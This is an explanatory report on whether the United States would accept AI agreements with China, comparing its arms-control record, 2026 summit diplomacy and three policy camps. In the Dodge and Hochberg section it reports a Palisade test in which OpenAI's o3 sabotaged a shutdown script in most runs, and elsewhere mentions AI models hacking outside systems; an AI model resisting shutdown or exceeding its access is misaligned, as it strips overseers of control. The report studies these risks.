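# Would the United States accept AI agreements for the reasons it accepted arms control?

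## The American record on arms control and the five drivers behind it

Arms control means agreements between states that limit the development, possession or use of weapons. The United States has taken part in it since the early Cold War, mostly with the Soviet Union and later with Russia. In a small number of treaties, it accepted binding limits on its own arsenal and let foreign inspectors onto its soil to check that it complied. It has also abandoned talks, voted down a treaty its president had signed, and withdrawn from treaties.

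Governments and researchers now discuss whether comparable agreements could cover advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An AI agreement is an agreement between states that limits, monitors or requires warning of advanced AI development or use. The most important one would be between the United States and China, where the leading developers are. The nuclear treaties are the usual model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collected the standard objections to the comparison. One is that AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. Others are that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, that experts disagree about the risks, and that nobody can predict how fast AI will advance.

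Hatz replies that comparing two technologies can be worthwhile even when they differ, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The American record allows a fairly specific comparison. The United States accepted arms control limits in some circumstances and refused them in others, and anyone who can identify those circumstances can look for them in the case of AI.

### How the United States becomes bound

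The president negotiates and signs a treaty. Signing does not bind the country to the terms, though a state that has signed should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The president then sends the text to the Senate for its advice and consent. The Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate may attach conditions, such as a duty to report on the other side's compliance or a fixed reading of a disputed clause. After the Senate consents, the president, not the Senate, ratifies the treaty by signing a formal instrument and exchanging it with the other party or depositing it.

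Congress can also approve an agreement by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. A president can conclude an executive agreement without Congress, or issue a joint statement that has political weight but no legal force. But under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, a president may commit the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way only by treaty or with authority from Congress. Nobody has had to settle whether a commercial AI model counts as an armament. The answer may not matter much, because a limit on training would apply to private companies, and a president would probably need a statute to enforce it against them.

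The United States can leave an arms control treaty more easily than it can join one. Presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, each time without a Senate vote.

### Two ways of checking compliance

National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it uses to check compliance without entering another state's territory. The US–Soviet agreements of 1972 relied on them alone. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its weapons from them. Remote monitoring works well for large things that stand outdoors and take a long time to build, such as missile silos, building-sized radars and submarines in known shipyards. It is poorly suited to anything under a roof, and it cannot show how many warheads are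 under a missile's nose cone.

On-site inspection fills that gap by sending people or instruments into the other side's facilities. Moscow refused it for decades and then accepted it in the INF Treaty, which put resident inspectors outside a missile plant in each country. New START, the last US–Russian arms control treaty, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year in addition to regular exchanges of data about missiles, bombers and bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further in one respect, since its inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants.

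Monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that an adversary can exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. Ding, in a 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation that Hatz summarizes, found a similar problem even among states trying to help each other. The more complex the technology, the more trust the exchange needed, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

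### The five drivers

Explanations of why the United States said yes tend to come back to five circumstances, or drivers.

1. A peer rival accepted the same limits. A peer rival is an adversary close enough in capability that its restraint is worth paying for with one's own. A state far ahead gives up more than it receives, and a state far behind suspects a trap. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, came when only the United States had the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance.
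2. The two sides were mutually vulnerable: each could do the other unacceptable harm and neither could prevent it. If extra weapons buy no extra safety, a limit on them gives up little. Boudreaux and colleagues argue on these lines that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only after the superpowers had reached this state.
3. Inspectors or satellites could count the objects. A ceiling of 1,550 warheads means something only if the other side can tell 1,550 from 2,500, and can tell in time to respond.
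4. The affected industry supported the agreement, or at least did not fight it. Companies know their own plants better than any senator does, so their word on whether inspection is tolerable carries weight.
5. The president struck a bargain that won two-thirds of the Senate. If every senator votes, 34 can block a treaty. The last few votes usually have a price, either conditions in the Senate's resolution or a side payment, meaning something outside the treaty such as spending on weapons.

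The five drivers are a hypothesis about a short record. Historians would add other causes, including Mikhail Gorbachev's readiness to accept inspection, the strain on the Soviet economy, and mass protest against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s.

### The record, case by case

The table assesses eight cases on the five drivers. The entries are judgments, and a specialist could dispute several. "Little role" means private firms had no large civilian business at stake.

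| Case | Outcome | Peer rival accepted | Mutual vulnerability | Countable objects | Industry support | Senate bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty and SALT I (1972) | In force 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little role | Yes |
| INF Treaty (1987) | In force 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little role | Yes |
| START I (1991) | In force 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little role | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (US consent 1997) | In force 1997 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
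| New START (2010) | In force 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little role | Yes |
| Anti-satellite talks (1978–79) | Lapsed | Partly | Uneven | No | Little role | Never reached |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Senate rejected it, 1999 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Divided | No |
| Inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention | US refused it, 2001 | No | No | No | No | Never reached |

The ABM Treaty restricted missile defenses to two sites on each side, while SALT I, the companion agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. SALT I was an interim agreement that both houses approved by joint resolution, so its "yes" in the last column means it passed a process easier than the one for treaties. The INF Treaty eliminated each side's ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. START I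 cut each side to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, and New START cut each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons for every member.

The Senate column is the least informative, because a treaty cannot enter into force for the United States without the Senate's votes, so every accepted treaty has them by definition. The test ban, which would have outlawed all nuclear explosions, shows that apparently good strategic reasons are not enough to win those votes. Russia and China had both signed it, though neither had ratified it by the time of the vote. The nuclear powers were as vulnerable to each other as ever, and seismic sensors could detect all but the smallest tests. The treaty still failed to win even a simple majority.

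Of the five drivers, countability comes closest to being necessary. It holds for all the nuclear agreements Washington accepted. It holds only partly for the chemical agreement, because inspectors could count shells and tanks of agent, but the ingredients also pass through ordinary factories. It fails for anti-satellite weapons, because many things that can maneuver in orbit or send a beam into orbit could serve as one. It also fails for biological weapons, because a small laboratory can make a dangerous quantity and the same equipment makes vaccines.

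The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 without a peer rival or mutual vulnerability, which suggests that neither is necessary for it to accept arms control. The Soviet Union was gone, Russia ratified only after the United States did, and no American planner thought that chemical weapons created mutual vulnerability. But the United States had already decided to get rid of its chemical weapons, so the convention required other countries to do what it was doing anyway. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to give up using chemical weapons even in retaliation once the convention took effect.

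That suggests a sixth circumstance beyond the usual five: whether the country still wants what it would be limiting. The United States plainly still wants AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So the one case in which the United States accepted limits without a peer rival is weak evidence that it would do so again.

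Across the whole table, industry support looks helpful but not necessary, since the United States accepted four of the five agreements without it. Missile makers sold only to the government, which kept buying the weapons the treaties allowed. Industry support seems to matter more when inspectors would enter civilian businesses. American chemical manufacturers backed the chemical convention and the United States accepted it, while drug companies opposed the biological protocol and the United States refused it. Two cases prove little, but these are the two most like AI, where private companies own both the models and many of the data centers.

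Four of the five acceptances involve the same pair of rivals and the same family of weapons, so a peer rival, mutual vulnerability and countable objects nearly always appear together. There are too few cases to separate their effects. The safest reading is that the United States has accepted serious limits on weapons it still valued only when all three were present.

### Four kinds of AI agreement

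Whether an AI agreement would need the same support depends on what it requires. Proposals fall into four kinds.

An incident channel is a line through which one government can tell another that an AI system has gone wrong, or ask whether an AI-driven attack was deliberate. It is modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A channel requires only that both governments want to avoid an accidental conflict. It sets no limits and needs no inspectors, and a president can create one without the Senate.

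A rule on use forbids a particular application of AI without restricting its development. The standard example is that a human, not a machine, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it gave up nothing by agreeing to a joint version. The weakness of such a rule is that it is hard to verify, because satellites can't show how much of a command system runs on software, and the software can change overnight.

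Advance warning of large training runs goes a step further because it involves companies. Training is the computation that produces a model, and its size is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A warning agreement would set a compute threshold and require each government to declare any run above it before the run began. A close precedent is the 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of long-range missiles. Each side's sensors can detect a missile launch within minutes, so it would quickly know if the other had failed to give notice. A training run inside a data center is much harder to detect. A warning agreement for AI would therefore need a rival that reciprocates, some way to count computing power, and companies willing to disclose their plans.

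A cap on training would forbid runs above the threshold. Only this kind of agreement resembles SALT or START, and it would require all five drivers at once. It would also hold back the AI industry's next generation of products, whereas ceilings on warheads never stopped an American company from selling a civilian product.

Because the four agreements differ so much, success with a less demanding one is weak evidence that a more demanding one would succeed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline nine years before they first limited long-range missiles, and much happened in between.

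### Where diplomacy stood in early December 2026

Most of the older arms control structure is gone. New START expired on February 5, 2026. On-site inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. No successor was ready, so no treaty now limits the size of the American or Russian nuclear arsenal.

No replacement is in sight either. In Shenzhen on November 19, Presidents Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point joint declaration. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows that they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits and did not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the declaration also gives no date for the dialogue and does not mention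 a three-way reduction treaty, which Trump has sought since his first term. China has consistently refused such a treaty, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Its refusal shows how the peer-rival driver affects the weaker side, since a state that is behind will not agree to freeze the gap.

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new round of talks, describes the Lima statement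 as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the administration changed in Washington.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). They signed nothing on AI at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

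Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25 produced the most extensive written commitments on AI between the two countries. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which closely match. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House used "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing wrote "in November". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two sides would also speed up work on military crisis communications. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident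 reporting channel*. Neither government's text on AI mentions notice of training runs, which is different from early warning of threats. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, concluded that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

The November meeting in Shenzhen produced no new text, as far as the published documents show, but Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His account, as AsiaOne reports it, leaves the scope unclear. He said at one point that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that the agreement covered "major" military operations. Only the first version would cover every drone strike and every automated air defense, and without a document nobody can say which one the leaders meant.

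In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report lists no agreement on military AI and does not mention the September dialogue or the incident channel. According to Reuters, Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. But Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

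Of the four kinds of agreement, the two governments have put an incident channel in writing. They have a joint statement from 2024 on nuclear decisions and an oral report of something broader. They have announced nothing on notice of training runs or on a cap. Meanwhile, they continue to compete. AsiaOne reported that in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

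Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue. If they signed an agreement that needed the Senate's approval, it would probably go to the Congress that sits from January 2027. The president's party will not control that Congress after its losses in the November elections.

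## Three views on whether an AI agreement could meet the drivers

Writers on AI agreements between the United States and China fall roughly into three camps. Some think the drivers behind arms control are present for AI, or could be soon, and that the two countries should jointly slow or halt development. Others think the drivers are missing and that the United States should refuse to sign any agreement. A third group thinks a cap on training is unachievable but a smaller agreement is possible. Few of these writers use the five drivers as a framework, and some are borderline between two camps. Most of their premises concern the first three drivers (a peer rival, mutual vulnerability and countable objects), and they write much less about companies and senators.

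### View one: an agreement can meet the drivers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, has warned for years that superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could wipe out humanity. Members of its technical governance team have written a full draft of the agreement they would like governments to reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles, with commentary and historical precedents. The agreement would stop progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

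The argument starts from the claim that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably do what its makers want. If anyone built one soon, it could kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. The United States and China therefore each have a reason to stop if the other does. Neither can solve the problem alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause that other countries ignored might last a couple of years before they caught up. But together the two countries have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else, and each can check on the other because advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. If both governments understood the danger, they would have a motive to agree and a way to verify the agreement.

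This is an unusual form of mutual vulnerability, because each side has to fear the other's mistakes as well as its own, rather than a deliberate attack as in the Cold War. The argument also gives the United States a reason to make concessions in return for China's restraint even though China is behind, because a six-month lead is worth little if both sides die whoever wins. The authors think that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade a government, since nuclear power regulators already act on much smaller risks.

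The draft puts the United States and China in charge. They are the only initial members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The agreement's main limits are compute thresholds.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
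| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The ban's threshold is below the size of training runs that companies had already completed when the authors wrote. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the authors estimate that 50 to 100 models were above the threshold by the middle of that year. Companies could keep running and selling access to those models, but they could not train larger successors. The authors cite two precedents for setting a limit below existing levels: START I, which required each side to retire more than 4,000 warheads, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

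The United States would have to open a great deal to monitoring. The rules cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days the government would have to find every such cluster, move any that were outside declared facilities into one, and hand over a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. Owners would keep their chips, but inspectors would have continuing access to them. Before a training run in the middle band, inspectors could examine all the code and data under supervision. Monitoring could be lighter at military and intelligence sites, with fewer foreigners inside.

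New START's inspectors, by comparison, visited only military sites. The authors reply that American companies already live with permanent inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without one. But those inspectors work for the American government, while some data center inspectors would work for China.

The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, at sites suspected of hiding prohibited work. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's call. But the council has to reach consensus first, so either Washington or Beijing could block an inspection on its own soil.

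Two other provisions go beyond anything in the nuclear treaties. The first bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because better software would let a permitted training run produce a prohibited result. The second lets a country withdraw on 12 months' notice, but only after it gives up or disables its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it could face sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. The treaties that American presidents have left since 2002 imposed no such conditions. The paper acknowledges finding no precedent that goes as far as its exit terms.

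They acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead, could expose sensitive information, and would hurt companies and financial markets. They also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it. As an illustration, they describe how the two governments could reach it in stages. The first stage is joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second is secure channels and notice of large training runs. Limits come only after that. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 would belong to the second stage.

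The draft controls training and mostly leaves companies free to run the models they have. The authors say, though, that this will no longer be enough once AI can do a large part of AI research itself, because governments would then also need to control how companies use models.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) ties the argument more closely to current politics. Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz wrote it for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, shortly before Xi's September visit. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed a letter asking the government to support international efforts to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development deliberately so that people can keep control of it. Both companies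 endorsed the letter.

Their central claim is that the two governments need self-interest, not trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks it has its own laboratories under control. The authors argue that it has most reason to fear an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. That gives Beijing a selfish interest in how Washington restrains American companies. Washington had started to restrain them, despite its dislike of regulation. Its export controls had kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks.

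On September 8, Bessent rejected a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress points out that this objection depends on what China does, so a Chinese offer might remove it, though the Center admits that it might not. The Center did not expect a treaty in September. It asked instead for an emergency line, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. The summit produced the emergency line. The Center's near-term proposals hardly differ from view three, but they belong in view one because the Center wants both countries to slow down together.

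Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements with Moscow, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made an early version of the case in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They argued that only two countries could train the most sophisticated models, which gave them a brief chance to set rules. They also thought that rivals could cooperate before each was vulnerable to the other. Washington and Moscow had found shared interests while each was still trying to get ahead. For example, they had stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere to protect their own people from fallout. Kissinger and Allison wanted talks between the two countries' presidents and eventually an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

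But they would not have supported the draft from Berkeley. They wrote that no great power had ever given up a technology that a competitor might use to threaten its survival, and they grouped proposals to pause or abolish AI with the failed plans of the 1940s. They also thought AI would be harder to count than missiles. People who hold view one therefore disagree seriously about whether fear of AI can overcome fear of a rival.

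### View two: the drivers are missing and Washington should refuse

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank focused on nuclear deterrence, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the middle of the article, which contains much of their argument about AI as an industry, after a conversation with one of them. Their argument has five steps.

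1. The United States and China want different world orders, and AI is a means of getting one's way. An agreement about the means leaves the quarrel where it was.
2. AI is an industrial capability and not a class of weapon, so there is nothing suitable to count or cap.
3. China is behind in leading models and in the hardware that runs them. Anything that slows everyone down helps China catch up.
4. American law would make American companies obey an agreement. The Communist Party would see to it that Chinese companies did not have to.
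5. The United States and its allies control inputs that China needs, and can withhold them without China's signature.

It follows that an agreement would bind one side and distract it from a policy that works better.

On the second step, Dodge and Hochberg accuse both governments of a "category error". Arms control has methods for counting and limiting weapons. In AI, countries compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, which are also ordinary resources of a modern economy. The same model can write a legal brief, write a phishing campaign or help design a protein, and an inspector would find the same inventory in each case.

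The fourth step rests on history. After the First World War, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles but did nothing that made it stop, so better monitoring of AI would not answer the objection. Dodge and Hochberg make a similar argument about Moscow, which they say repeatedly violated agreements during and after the Cold War while American institutions ruled out cheating at home. They also see bad faith in China's conduct on AI. In July 2025, China's premier proposed a new world organization for AI cooperation. Less than four months later, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool for an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work.

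They also fear that a body for governing AI would spread the technology. Their example is Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the equipment it provided and the people it trained ended up in weapons programs. A trailing country has much to gain from an organization that delays the leader and shares the leader's knowledge.

They would instead deny China the technology for advanced AI. The machines that print advanced chips, the designs, the packaging and much of the talent are in the United States or allied countries. They cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years, and think it could last ten only if controls cover cloud access, software and the movement of experts as well as chips. They admit that the present controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with fraud over servers that reportedly contained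 restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities that had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. They take the leaks as a reason to tighten the controls, and also as a sign that a treaty would fare badly, since even hardware, the easiest part of AI to see, is hard to control.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument does not assume that AI is safe. They cite a 2025 test by the research group Palisade. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. The number fell to 7 when the model was told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg agree with Scher and colleagues that limiting the spread of the most advanced systems is extremely important, but they want the United States to do it alone, moving as fast as it can.

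R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, which the free-market think tank published the week before the May 2026 summit, makes a narrower objection. It argues that agreements between great powers fail in two ways. In the first, a country leaves openly. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the main naval powers limited the tonnage of their battleships and spent about a decade planning their fleets around those limits. Japan renounced the treaty in 1934 and began to build without restriction, leaving the others with navies organized around limits that Japan no longer recognized.

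In the second failure, a country stays in the agreement and cheats. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street considers this the worse outcome, because the countries that complied had no warning. It blames both failures on weak verification and easy defection, and thinks AI agreements would have both problems. AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because counting a model's parameters (the numbers inside it) does not show what the model can do. A research program that complies also looks just like one that does not.

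The biological convention fits the claim about verification, but the naval treaty fits it poorly, because battleships are among the easiest weapons to count and the treaty still collapsed when Japan left. If that case is a guide, an AI agreement would need protection against open withdrawal even if inspectors could count every chip. The exit clause in the Berkeley draft is one attempt to provide that protection.

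R Street supports regular dialogue with China, hotlines, voluntary norms and even an effort to build consensus on AI in military systems, all of which leave American developers free. Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, call multilateral frameworks "a diversion at best". R Street worries that officials who want something to show for a summit may turn a conversation into metrics and commitments, and it considers the Treasury, which led the American side, badly placed to resist this. If someone solved verification, R Street's objection would lose much of its force, but Dodge and Hochberg's would not, because theirs rests on what Beijing wants and how the two legal systems work.

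### View three: a cap is out of reach, but a smaller bargain is not

Supporters of view three accept much of view two's account of the rivalry. They expect both countries to keep racing and neither to sign a cap soon. But rivals can still want to avoid the same dangers, such as a false alarm, an accident that looks like an attack, or a terrorist group with a powerful model. A measure aimed only at those dangers barely changes the balance of power, so it needs fewer of the drivers than a treaty that limits what each side can build.

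Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's center for global affairs, applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). It thinks a return to superpower-style treaties is unlikely to work now that there are three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes. It sees more promise in narrow measures that involve both AI and nuclear weapons, and has started a project to look for ones that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept.

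The most demanding proposal in this camp is reciprocal warning. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which each country would declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold. Such a run would be illegal unless its operator had declared it and allowed monitoring. The agreement would set no limit on model size, so the two countries would give up only the ability to train large models in secret.

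Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes how an agreement might work. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A technical body run jointly by the two governments would receive narrow reports from those records, compare them with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if they did not match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Speed matters more than it did for missiles, because if monitors discover a secret training run only after the operator has finished the model and copied it, the other side has had no warning.

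Daley argues that a government would want this only if three conditions hold. Both countries must expect AI development to continue, neither can expect a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency response to a surprise must outweigh the value of secrecy. If a big enough lead would bring a permanent and decisive advantage, the country in front would have no reason to take part, although the country behind might be eager. Daley assumes that the two sides have room for a bargain and does not try to prove it. He also expects monitoring itself to cause trouble, because the fear of spying and doubts about compliance tend to reinforce each other.

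Reciprocal warning would still need chips that can be counted and companies that cooperate, but it would not need parity or the full Cold War form of mutual vulnerability, which Daley thinks an AI race may never produce.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the dialogue and incident channel announced in September as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals understand each other and make an accidental conflict less likely. She does not count them as arms control because they do not restrain either country's AI, shift the balance between them or provide for verification. In her account, the measures rest on a shared worry about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons. China warned of miscalculation and escalation from military AI in a 2021 position paper. Lonergan says Beijing also judges the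 risks of AI by the security of the party's rule. The Center for American Progress paper treats that concern as a reason for Beijing to bargain, but it also means that the two governments may have different dangers in mind when they talk about security.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, wants each country to make its AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Sheehan (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. The most important decisions would be domestic. Talks could help officials and experts exchange methods, such as tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control, and learn how seriously the other side takes a risk. An American official cannot simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to be testing for something, but a long conversation tends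 to show whether the counterpart has thought about it.

Some of these exchanges could help a rival build better AI, since a test for a dangerous ability can come close to showing how to build it. Sheehan favors techniques that add far more safety than capability. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, for example, he thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt it. He would not offer China chips in return for cooperation on safety, because he thinks a government that takes up safety as a half-hearted concession will not do it well. If relief from export controls is all that China wants, he would have the United States walk away. He would see binding agreements as a bonus. He concedes that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

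In the Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander build on Sheehan's idea but propose the narrowest cooperation of anyone in this camp. They want specialists to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks in only three areas: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Neither side would adopt a method because the other had. They rule out a treaty and do not even seek shared norms. Their example is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They think Biden and Xi negotiated only its timing and setting, since each had his own reasons for the policy.

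In their commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with two people who expect more from the talks. Chris McGuire, an official in the Biden administration, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the dialogue could become a mechanism for handling crises, with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come later, once the two sides have built a minimum of trust. They would exclude from the talks both export controls and American pressure over China's open-weight models, which anyone may download. McGuire agrees about export controls.

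The proposals under view three therefore vary widely. Washington would learn of a large Chinese training run before it started under Daley's binding proposal, but only if China chose to mention it under the non-binding Brookings proposal. R Street could accept most of what Lonergan and Brookings propose but would have to reject Daley's plan. The companies' role is also unsettled. In the week of the May summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) urged the government to draw on AI developers' expertise in preparing for talks while remembering that they have interests of their own. Under Daley's plan, developers would be more than advisers, because their own records would be the main evidence of compliance.

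So far the two governments have moved only at the less demanding end of this range.

### Where the views part

- **How long does a lead in AI last, and what is it worth?** If rivals catch up within months, their restraint is worth more to the United States than if an early lead becomes permanent.
- **Could an AI accident or attack that starts in one country do unacceptable harm in the other?** What each government believes about this matters as much as the answer. Past incidents, and how leaders reacted to them, are the main evidence.
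- **Can one country detect a large undeclared training run in the other before it ends?** Field trials of monitoring could show this, and also how many secrets inspectors would learn along the way.
- **Would a limit on computing power still limit what AI can do as software improves?** The evidence is how quickly the computing power needed for a given ability falls.
- **Would China comply, and would the United States respond if it did not?** China's record under existing agreements bears on the first half, and American reactions to past violations on the second.
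- **Do export controls hold China back more reliably than an agreement would?** Smuggling, cloud access and the progress of Chinese chipmakers can all be measured, at least roughly.
- **Do small agreements lead to larger ones?** Scher and colleagues hope so and R Street fears so. The Cold War record shows how often it happened and how long it took.

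## Whether an American lead removes the reason to bargain

A country has reason to make concessions for a rival's restraint only if the rival has something to give up. If Russia could never have built more than 300 warheads, a treaty that limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 each would have restrained only the United States. Dodge and Hochberg object to an AI agreement on the same grounds, because China is behind the United States.

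That objection depends on how far ahead the United States is, how long it will stay ahead, and what it gains by being first. Researchers have measured the lead in several ways, and their results range from almost nothing to a factor of 25.

### Months ahead in models

Most estimates measure the American lead by how much earlier an American model reached a Chinese model's score on a set of tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index of general ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, did the same with its own tests when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI 2026).

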